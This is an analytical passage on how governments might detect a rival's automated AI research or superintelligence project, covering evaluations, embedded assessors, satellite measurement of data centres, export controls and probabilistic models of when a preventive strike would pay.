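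A company may also exaggerate to impress investors or recruits, and a government may do so to look too far ahead to challenge. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold while it was preparing to sell shares, so a suspicious analyst in Beijing could dismiss the announcement as advertising. The same analyst might instead believe it, because false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and a company known for its safety policy gains little from admitting that it has reached a warning level. Public evidence often supports two opposite readings, and an intelligence service that already fears the worst will tend to choose the alarming one.

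Even honest reports can become more alarming as others repeat them. METR's estimate concerns improvement on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain. AP (2026) omitted that limit from its opening sentence, which reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. A head of government is more likely to see a sentence like AP's than METR's confidence interval.

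Outsiders can also learn from what a laboratory stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A laboratory that suddenly stopped reporting how much of its research AI leads would raise similar suspicion. But companies also withhold results to protect themselves from competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, and this is a more common reason for secrecy than a superintelligence project. Silence is also weaker evidence in AI than it was in nuclear physics, where open publication had been normal, because AI companies already keep most of their methods secret.

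### What could give outsiders a better view

Espionage offers the most direct view, but it is very provocative because a spy sent only to check for automation would want many of the same files as a spy sent to copy the technology. According to Bot Mutiny, the material redacted at Anthropic included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. METR found such evidence the most useful for judging how much AI was speeding up the work, and Anthropic feared that it would help other developers. A company that discovered the theft could not tell which purpose the spy had, and the spy's government might have both. An intelligence service could limit itself to less valuable information, such as how many people still work at the laboratory, but a company that found the break-in would have to guess whether the spy had stopped there.

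Published evaluations carry no such risk, and a foreign government can repeat many of them on models that anyone can use. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in the original version. An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding, but were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the results useful.

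Tests of judgment may be the most useful to an outsider. According to the formula, the last few tasks that people still do have the greatest effect on speed, and choosing what to investigate next is probably one of them. If a model began designing evaluations that experts wanted to use, that would be a better warning than another record score on a coding test. It would not prove that research had been automated, because test scores do not show how the laboratory is using the model.

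Evaluations are also becoming somewhat less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to research were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's models score near the maximum on a growing number of the company's tests, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Outsiders also cannot test a model until it is released. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* warned that judgments from public evidence could come late if companies did not release their most powerful systems quickly.

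Analysts sometimes use commercial data instead, which can mislead in other ways. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Combined growth would have sped up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had changed its pace, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, which made Anthropic a larger part of the total.

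Embedded assessors are outside experts who work within a laboratory and see its internal data, so they are not limited to studying released models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledged that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories and promised to bring in assessors from several organisations. These assessors would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, report incidents, and monitor figures such as the share of research led by AI and the use of computing power.

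Assessors are valuable because they can publish a conclusion without publishing the secrets behind it. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust. In principle, an assessor could answer a single question, such as whether people still choose a laboratory's experiments, without disclosing anything that would help a competitor.

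Such an answer would help a rival government only if it believed the assessor. Beijing would have to rely on METR, a Californian non-profit that works at an American company's invitation and has acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. Assessors chosen by both governments would be easier to believe, but the company would have to give building access to people it suspected of working for its rival. Laboratories would therefore find it hardest to accept the checks most likely to reassure a foreign government, though an assessor who could take only an agreed answer out of the building would pose less risk than one who could take notes.

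Staff could disclose who actually makes the decisions, which no test can reveal. They are probably more reliable on that than on numerical estimates. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR found that a survey of how employees used the company's models provided little information about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An engineer who feels 12 times as productive may be badly wrong about that number, but would know whether a manager still reviewed the models' plans before they were carried out.

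A single witness can be mistaken, resentful or planted by a government that wants to mislead. Several people from different teams who described the same change would be more convincing, especially if their accounts matched a change in what the laboratory released or how it used its chips. The leading laboratory's own government can also compel testimony. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's findings. A trailing state can't compel a foreign company to testify, so it depends on what the company's employees are free to say. The United States would therefore probably learn less from the staff of Chinese laboratories than China can learn from the staff of American ones.

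## What a surge in computing power or a declared project reveals

A trailing state can estimate how much computing power a laboratory has without a source inside it. The largest AI data centres need as much electricity as a city, and anyone who buys commercial satellite images can follow their construction. Learning what the chips are doing is much harder. Governments and companies use words like "superintelligence" too freely for a public declaration to settle the question.

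### Measuring a data centre from outside

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks sites by the electrical power available to their computing hardware. It put New Carlisle, a site shared by Amazon and Anthropic, first in November with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

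Colossus 2 is the largest when measured by computing capacity instead of power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and its cost at $35.8 billion.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers get such figures. A data centre resembles a warehouse from above, so they look for three things a warehouse lacks: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful for measurement, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat that has to leave the building. The researchers count the cooling units and fans, measure the fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW.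 A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure.

Analysts can check the images against documents. American companies usually need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, which lists the number and power of the generators to be installed. Companies also tell investors about their sites. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, disclosed that the first cluster there had about 110,000 processors drawing 210 MW. Epoch AI added 14 per cent for other equipment to get 239 MW, compared with the roughly 200 MW that the cooling visible in images a few weeks earlier could have supported.

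The power estimates are still rough. About 80 per cent of the time, the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of Epoch AI's figure, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW probably uses between about 700 and 1,400 MW. Epoch AI once estimated 1,500 MW for Microsoft's Wisconsin site after mistaking one type of cooler for another, and noticed the error only because the building was too small to use that much power.

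Paperwork can also lag behind construction. In Southaven, Mississippi, gas turbines supply power to SpaceX's data centres across the state border. Campaigners who sued in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines; the state regulator then confirmed 46. The data company Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images taken in mid-May. Some planned data centres are never built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build. A foreign analyst who relied on such requests would overestimate the build-up.

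The same methods work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged from blurred fan blades and cars parked outside that one building had begun operating. They could tell that only two of the site's three zones were for AI because the third lacked the necessary cooling. By August 2026 the site had about 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

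### What the chips are doing

A rival wants to know whether the chips are training a new model, running AI research agents or serving customers, but satellite images cannot show this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* defends the images as an independent check on company announcements, because it found cases where these did not match activity on the ground. But it accepts that the images cannot show the chips. Two sceptics it cites, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, add that even the number of chips and the power they use are hard to work out.

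Better instruments would only partly reveal what the chips are being used for. An inspector might be able to recognise training by the fast connections it needs between chips. But a research agent designing an experiment and a chatbot answering a customer are both trained models producing output, and they may be the same model on the same chips. It is therefore very hard to distinguish automated research, the use that would most alarm a rival, from ordinary commercial use.

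A site can also switch quickly from serving customers to training a model and back. If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one training run, at the rate MIRI's researchers assumed for their draft treaty, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day and serve customers for the rest of the month. That run would be a hundred times the treaty's proposed ceiling.

An AI laboratory can gain computing power by taking over an existing data centre, which leaves no construction for a satellite to photograph. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, agreed in May 2026 to take all the capacity of SpaceX's older Memphis site, equivalent to 276,000 H100s. This deal became public, but Epoch AI notes that such arrangements are often secret. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data centre in 2017, and Meta converted it to advanced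 AI in early 2025. That change did leave traces, because the site's power is due to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026.

A surge is difficult to define because computing capacity normally grows so quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a trailing state decided to act when a rival built a site twice as large as any before it, normal growth would set off the trigger within about seven months. A trigger based on departures from the trend would not be much better, because new capacity is added in large blocks. For example, Colossus 2 doubled in capacity between April and June 2026, when SpaceX finished a planned expansion.

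### A false alarm and a missed alarm

Arnold's article in AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which a government misreads a build-up. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is trying to build superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. American officials begin sabotage, and China retaliates. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia shows how such a mistake could arise. Huawei owns the chips there, and Epoch AI lists no user for them. The next building could reportedly hold 100,000 AI processors, enough for a large commercial service or a serious research effort.

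Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are, as its *Geopolitics of AI* describes. Such records could reveal a stockpile before anyone had built a data centre to house it, but they show only where the chips went.

The opposite mistake has already happened in a mild form. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, competed with leading American models although the company had used far less money and infrastructure. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. R1 shook financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold quotes *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, which inferred that American intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not followed it with a warning.

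That inference may be too strong, since officials can be surprised by something their agencies told them about. R1 also didn't give China a disabling advantage, or even put it ahead. But American officials learned how capable DeepSeek was because it released the model for anyone to use. If it had kept R1 for its own research, they might have gone on underestimating the company.

A lower threshold for computing power would catch more projects like DeepSeek's, but it would also catch many more ordinary cloud services. To reduce either error without increasing the other, a government needs different evidence, such as what a laboratory's researchers are working on.

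### Rented and overseas computing power

A country's AI companies can use chips in other countries. If a Chinese laboratory rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, an analyst who counts only data centres in China will underestimate the laboratory's computing power. Even an analyst who finds the Malaysian site may not know who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless Washington makes data centres identify their customers.

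New US export controls on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, or in any other country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also tightened controls on chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that buyers there might divert them.

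The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. A cluster that size is far smaller than any in Epoch AI's rankings, and MIRI's researchers were unsure whether intelligence agencies could find even a cluster of 1,000. The controls could therefore give Washington information that satellites cannot. They also count linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid them just by splitting its chips among connected buildings.

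However, the controls depend on what suppliers know about their customers, and a customer can hide by renting computing power through an intermediary. The controls may also encourage Chinese laboratories to rely more on Chinese chips at home. Satellites can find large sites in China, but American officials will have no licence application that names the user.

Overseas computing power also complicates a decision to strike. A data centre in a third country may serve a rival laboratory alongside local banks and hospitals, and attacking it would bring another government into the conflict. China faces the same problem when American companies build data centres abroad.

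### Why civilian and military AI are hard to separate

States could avoid many of these mistakes if they could limit military AI and leave civilian AI alone. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, argue that states probably can't. They compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces.

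Nuclear technology is relatively easy to control because it has few uses, so an inspector who visits a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army, so an inspector would have to examine the code, the training data and how the owner uses the model. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a country was complying would also expose its military and commercial secrets. Two rivals that cannot accept this exposure have reason to keep competing even if both would prefer limits.

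Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable. Members could put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on distinctive hardware. Rocketry offers a precedent. American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles started out looking much alike, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground. Policy choices had made the two easy to tell apart, although that was not their purpose.

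The watermarking proposal would help more with drones and missiles than with the fear that might lead a rival to strike an AI project. A watermark could show that a model controls a weapon, but not whether an unmarked commercial model was helping its developer build a superintelligence, which a rival might fear more than any drone.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that states cannot control AI in general, but they think superintelligence would be an exception. Unlike most civilian AI, a project to build it would need the largest data centres, and no part of the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. States could also keep training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would see fewer secrets.

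Developments since then favour Vaynman and Volpe on this point. Even the largest data centres do ordinary commercial work. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business, so inspectors looking for a superintelligence project there would be examining a busy commercial site.

### When an announcement is informative

An announcement is informative if a government or company would be unlikely to make it unless it were true. Suppose China thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Washington is making an all-out attempt at superintelligence, and Washington then announces a new AI programme. If the announcement commits it to little, Washington might make it 90 per cent of the time when attempting superintelligence and 60 per cent of the time when not. China's estimate should then rise only to about 14 per cent. But if the programme tied up so much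 money and so many staff that a government with no such plan would announce it only 5 per cent of the time, China's estimate should rise to 67 per cent.

A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to keep a real attempt secret. If Washington would announce a real attempt only 30 per cent of the time, even the costly announcement should raise China's estimate of the chance that the attempt is real to only 40 per cent.

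A data centre's cost alone does not reveal its purpose, because a company may spend tens of billions of dollars on one just to meet customer demand. A laboratory's decision to turn away paying customers and keep its chips for research would reveal more. SpaceX's decision to rent out all of Colossus 1 therefore suggests that it was not putting everything into its own AI project, though the deal made Anthropic stronger.

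The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, but it advises Congress and cannot fund one itself. Katzke and Futerman judged that December that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed American military or industrial policy. The recommendation was evidence of what some influential Americans wanted. A law funding the programme or an order moving researchers into it would have been much stronger evidence of what the government was doing.

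Company declarations are so common that they are nearly useless as a trigger. Arnold notes that all the major American laboratories have named AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while leading Chinese ones cite the national aim of world leadership in AI by 2030. In 2025 Meta even named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. A foreign analyst would have learned more from Meta's Prometheus data center, which the company was already converting to advanced AI at great expense. In a chapter for Perry World House, Karl Mueller advises a leading government not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, but he admits that such a government has little influence on the public discussion compared with companies that want to attract investment.

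The word "superintelligence" has become less informative since the American government told federal agencies, in an executive order on 29 September 2026, to call all AI "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order did not change the legal definition of AI. BIS (2026) accordingly used "super intelligence (SI) chips" in its announcement of the export controls on remote access to mean the chips that data centres already use for ordinary AI.

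An official who knows about the order will discount the phrase. But a translation into Chinese loses the capital letters, and a summary for a head of government may omit the explanation. A "national Super Intelligence programme" could now be anything from a chatbot that helps with tax forms to an attempt to dominate the world. The change could also hide a real superintelligence project, because its name would no longer stand out in a budget.

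Rivals may still react to statements that don't bind a government to act. Mueller expects foreign audiences to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and to believe actions over words when the two conflict. A Chinese official who already feared an American bid for dominance could cite the 2024 recommendation, the new official name and the data centres as parts of one plan, even though different people had chosen each for different reasons.

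### The argument in The Manhattan Trap

Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they would also make a state project extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might prefer a limited attack, with the risk of a wider war, to certain defeat later.

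The paper argues that Washington could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no need to race. Washington might keep the project secret, though the paper calls this unlikely. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the contest would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

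Better security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the project's results and erasing the United States' lead, but success would give China more reason to attack. The strictest security would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives a state these payoffs:

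| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival is holding back, the state should hold back when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is greater than one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect verification could support an agreement. But the result depends heavily on how bad racing is. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. And a state that expected to win alone and keep control of its AI might value racing against a restrained rival at 12. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, as in RAND's model of mutual sabotage.

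The argument also applies to private projects, because China would fear the prospect of an American superintelligence even if a company were building it without a government programme. A declaration would matter mainly as a sign that Washington intended to control the result. If Chinese planners already treat private laboratories as part of American state power, a declaration might add little.

### Whether a state project could stay hidden

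Katzke and Futerman write that a superintelligence project would be "incredibly difficult to reliably keep secret", because it would need huge data centres that satellites could easily observe. Analysts could also watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.

The record since 2024 supports them on new construction. If a small research group can follow a Chinese site building by building with commercial images, an intelligence agency should be able to find a new site the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. This figure is a poor measure of what a state could hide, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out older and smaller sites and has fewer resources than a government.

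Smaller sites are a more serious difficulty. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that their claim would weaken if developers learned to spread a training run across several locations, or if better algorithms made much smaller runs enough. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 MW harder to discover, though a state would need at least ten of them to match the power of Colossus 2. Some buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, although Epoch AI expects this to become less practical as chips use more power. A dispersed project would still need fast links between its sites, and a great many people would have to keep quiet.

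A government could most easily hide a project by using data centres that already exist. The United States now has several vast ones that private companies use, and the government could take over part of one under a confidential contract, much as Anthropic took over Colossus 1. In 2024 it was still reasonable to assume that a state would have to build one for the purpose. Customers might notice if they lost access, and colleagues might notice if well-known researchers disappeared into secret work. The government could avoid alerting customers by taking a modest share of the chips at each of several sites. China might then be unaware of the project, even though it would know roughly how much computing power the project could use.

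## How uncertainty affects the timing of a strike

A trailing state that can count a rival's chips but can't see what they are used for has to decide whether to strike without being sure of the threat. It may strike a project that poses no threat or fail to strike one that does. Better evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but it takes time to collect, and the project may become harder to stop in the meantime.

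### A model of the decision

A short calculation shows how these pressures trade off. On average, a strike pays if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *q* is the chance that a strike would stop it, *L* is the loss averted by stopping it, and *C* is the loss from striking, including any retaliation. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 100, *C* is 30 and *q* is 0.6. Striking a real threat then gains 30 on average (60 minus 30), while striking a harmless project loses 30, so *p* has to exceed 50 per cent for a strike to be worthwhile.

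Suppose also that the government starts with *p* at 5 per cent and watches for signs such as a laboratory turning away customers to keep its chips for research. Each sign appears in 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the threat is real by four. The starting odds are 1 to 19. One sign makes them 4 to 19, or a probability of 17 per cent. A second raises *p* to 46 per cent and a third to 77 per cent, so the government crosses its threshold only at the third sign.

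The table applies three possible rules to 1,000 projects, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless.

| Signs required before a strike | Dangerous projects struck | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects struck | Share of strikes that hit a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| Two | 32 | 18 | 38 | 46% |
| Three | 26 | 24 | 8 | 77% |

Even under the strictest rule, which requires all three signs before a strike, nearly a quarter of strikes are against harmless projects. A harmless project has less than a 1 per cent chance of showing all three signs, but harmless projects far outnumber real threats. The rule also misses almost half of the real threats.

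### Signs that share a cause

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but real signs rarely are. A company whose products sell well will buy chips, hire engineers and give its AI agents more work, all at about the same time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and that it was running more experiments and delegating harder tasks. Li, Gao and colleagues note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that growth in OpenAI's computing power could partly explain these changes. A foreign analyst who treated each change as a separate sign would count some of the same evidence several times.

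Suppose that the second sign partly repeats the first and only doubles the odds, and that the third raises them by half. The probability then rises from 17 to 30 to 39 per cent, and the government never reaches its threshold. If all three signs come from one source, the probability should stay at 17 per cent, but a government that doesn't know they share a source will put it at 77 per cent.

Something similar happened to the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, though it involved a ship and not an AI project. Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that an intelligence report had described a Chinese vessel in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified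 the cargo. According to Schuler's summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made it look as if it had been checked. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

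CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the episode "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that it could have led to human extinction, but several more things would have had to go wrong for a boarding to lead to a nuclear exchange. The episode does show how one error passed through two documents and looked better supported afterwards. The officials avoided a false alarm because they still had time to go back to the source. They also had a specific claim about a cargo to check, whereas a report that a laboratory has automated its research may rest on an analyst's judgment about how its staff spend their time.

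### Beliefs about the stakes

If the government thinks that *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, and its starting guess meets that before any signs appear. In terms of odds, the threshold falls by slightly more than two independent signs would raise the government's estimate.

Two officials could therefore agree on every fact in the same intelligence and still disagree about whether to attack, because one thinks a rival's superintelligence would mean national extinction and the other thinks it would mean a decade of weak exports. More spying on the rival's laboratories would not settle this disagreement, but Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI might, because it bears directly on how much the trailing state stands to lose.

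The cost of a strike, *C*, may also be larger than the government first assumes. If *L* is 1,000 but the danger of nuclear war raises *C* to 300, the threshold returns to 50 per cent. A government that assumes the worst about its rival's AI but expects only a mild response to a strike will find almost any evidence sufficient to justify one.

### When it pays to wait

After two signs, *p* is 46 per cent and an immediate strike loses about 2.6 on average. The government could instead wait a month for a third sign, which has a 47 per cent chance of appearing. Suppose *q* falls to 0.5 during that month because the rival has made progress or protected its sites. If the sign appears, *p* rises to 77 per cent and a strike is worth 8.6. If it does not, *p* drops to 17 per cent and the government holds off, losing nothing. Waiting is therefore worth about 4 (47 per cent of 8.6), more than either striking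 now or giving up.

This advantage disappears if waiting a month lowers the chance of success too much. Once *q* falls below about 0.39, a strike would lose on average even after a third sign, so waiting for that sign has no benefit.

Waiting is most useful to a government that is close to its threshold. After three signs, an immediate strike is worth about 16, and waiting for a fourth is better only if *q* stays above about 0.59, so almost any delay does more harm than the information is worth. If *L* is 1,000, a government with two signs would strike whatever it learned in the next month, because even the 17 per cent probability that remains if no third sign appears is well above its threshold. Waiting would only lower its chance of success.

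Arnold, in AI Frontiers, describes the same choice between waiting for clearer information and attacking at once. In Arnold's version, the state believes that missing a real threat would endanger its existence, and that retaliation might harm it less than its rival's permanent dominance would. On those assumptions, the pressure to attack early comes from the state's belief about the stakes, which makes the quality of its evidence almost irrelevant.

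### How long a government could wait

How fast *q* falls depends on how long a rival would need to get from automated research to a superintelligence that could protect itself. Estimates range from minutes, hours or days in Bostrom's fastest scenarios to the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. These estimates are hard to compare because they start from different points, and nobody has precisely defined the end point.

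The most explicit recent calculation is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation starts from the point when AI can do all AI research. Better software then enlarges the AI workforce, which improves the software again, but new discoveries also become harder to find. The balance between these two effects is called *r*, and progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

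Studies of three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages from those studies to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, starting with 4.5 months for the first. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. The first three doublings would take more than ten of those months, and the ninth would take about two weeks.

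This is an estimate of how soon progress would become ten times as fast, not of when superintelligence would arrive, and it is very uncertain. In the least certain of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for *r* runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so progress there might fade instead of speeding up. Li and colleagues work through an example with a narrower range, from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives about a one in four chance that progress never accelerates without limit. If progress does accelerate without limit, the median time until the equations break down is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years.

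Practical obstacles could lengthen the process further. Chan and colleagues assume that no shortage of chips or data slows it. The largest training runs can already take three months or more, and any new weapons would also take time to test and manufacture, as Mazarr describes.

The next table shows how different intervals would affect the government with two signs if *q* starts at 0.6 and falls steadily to zero over the interval.

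| Time from automated research to superintelligence | *q* after waiting one month | Value of waiting for a third sign |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 4.1 |
| 18 months | 0.57 | 6.5 |

Waiting a month makes sense only if the interval is about three months or longer. If it is days or weeks, the government cannot learn anything in time, but with *p* at 46 per cent, an immediate strike still loses on average. A short interval is a reason to look for an earlier trigger, although earlier evidence is usually weaker. If the interval is years, the government has time to investigate and negotiate, but the rival also has time to disperse its data centres or rebuild after an attack, so *q* could fall even while superintelligence is still far off.

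### What even a perfect observer could know

Li and colleagues also ask how soon anyone could tell that runaway progress had begun. Their model uses the same averages as Chan and colleagues, but improvements arrive one at a time, at random moments, and each makes the next likely to come sooner. They imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement, knows how fast improvements used to arrive, and must distinguish acceleration from steady growth with no more than a 5 per cent chance of error.

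| Gain from each improvement | Improvements the observer must see | Average time this takes | Average time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

"Time left" means the time until progress in the model becomes infinite. That cannot happen in reality, so the figure is best read as the time until the model stops being useful. The pattern matters more than the dates. If progress comes in many small improvements, the observer gets enough data to detect the acceleration while most of the time remains, but if it comes in a few large jumps, the observer has almost no data until the end. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Li and colleagues stress that their figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

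Forecasts of the remaining time have about the same percentage error even as the end approaches. If each improvement is a doubling, the likely range runs from about half the average forecast to 1.7 times it. A forecast of ten months means five to 17 months, and a forecast of one month means about 15 to 50 days. The range shrinks in days, but a government that needs a fixed number of weeks to prepare can still easily be late.

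In the same case, a government that needed three months to respond and wanted to be 95 per cent sure of finishing in time would have to begin before the fifth doubling, but the ideal observer needs nine doublings to be confident. The government could begin on weaker evidence, as it would in the strike model, where anything above 50 per cent is enough. It would then accept a much higher risk of a false alarm than the observer does.

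Real intelligence services see only published papers, new AI models and scattered reports, whereas the observer in the model sees every improvement. Even counting results is difficult. For example, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because of an error. But a service may have a source who can report that the laboratory has stopped assigning people to choose experiments, and the observer in the model has no evidence of that kind.

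### A rival that knows it is being watched

So far we have taken *p* as given, but a rival decides whether to attempt superintelligence partly based on whether it expects others to notice and attack. Political scientists have studied this problem for hidden nuclear programmes, and Burdette and Demelash draw on several of their papers.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examined shifts in power that a state causes by choosing to arm. If a rival can see that choice, the threat of preventive war can deter the state from arming, and no war is necessary. War becomes possible when the rival can't see the choice clearly, because the state may then be tempted to arm in secret and the rival may attack a state that isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro applied this reasoning to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

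Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) studied the quality of intelligence in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*. A simple game with the numbers from the strike model shows why quality has surprising effects. In the game, an alarm sounds for 80 per cent of secret attempts at superintelligence and for 20 per cent of harmless projects, and the rival would rather not make an attempt if every alarm led to a strike. If the rival made attempts often, alarms would be convincing, the trailing state would always strike after one, and the rival would cut back. If the rival hardly ever made an attempt, the trailing state would ignore alarms, and the rival would try more often. The two settle where the trailing state, after an alarm, puts the chance of a real attempt at exactly 50 per cent, its threshold for striking.

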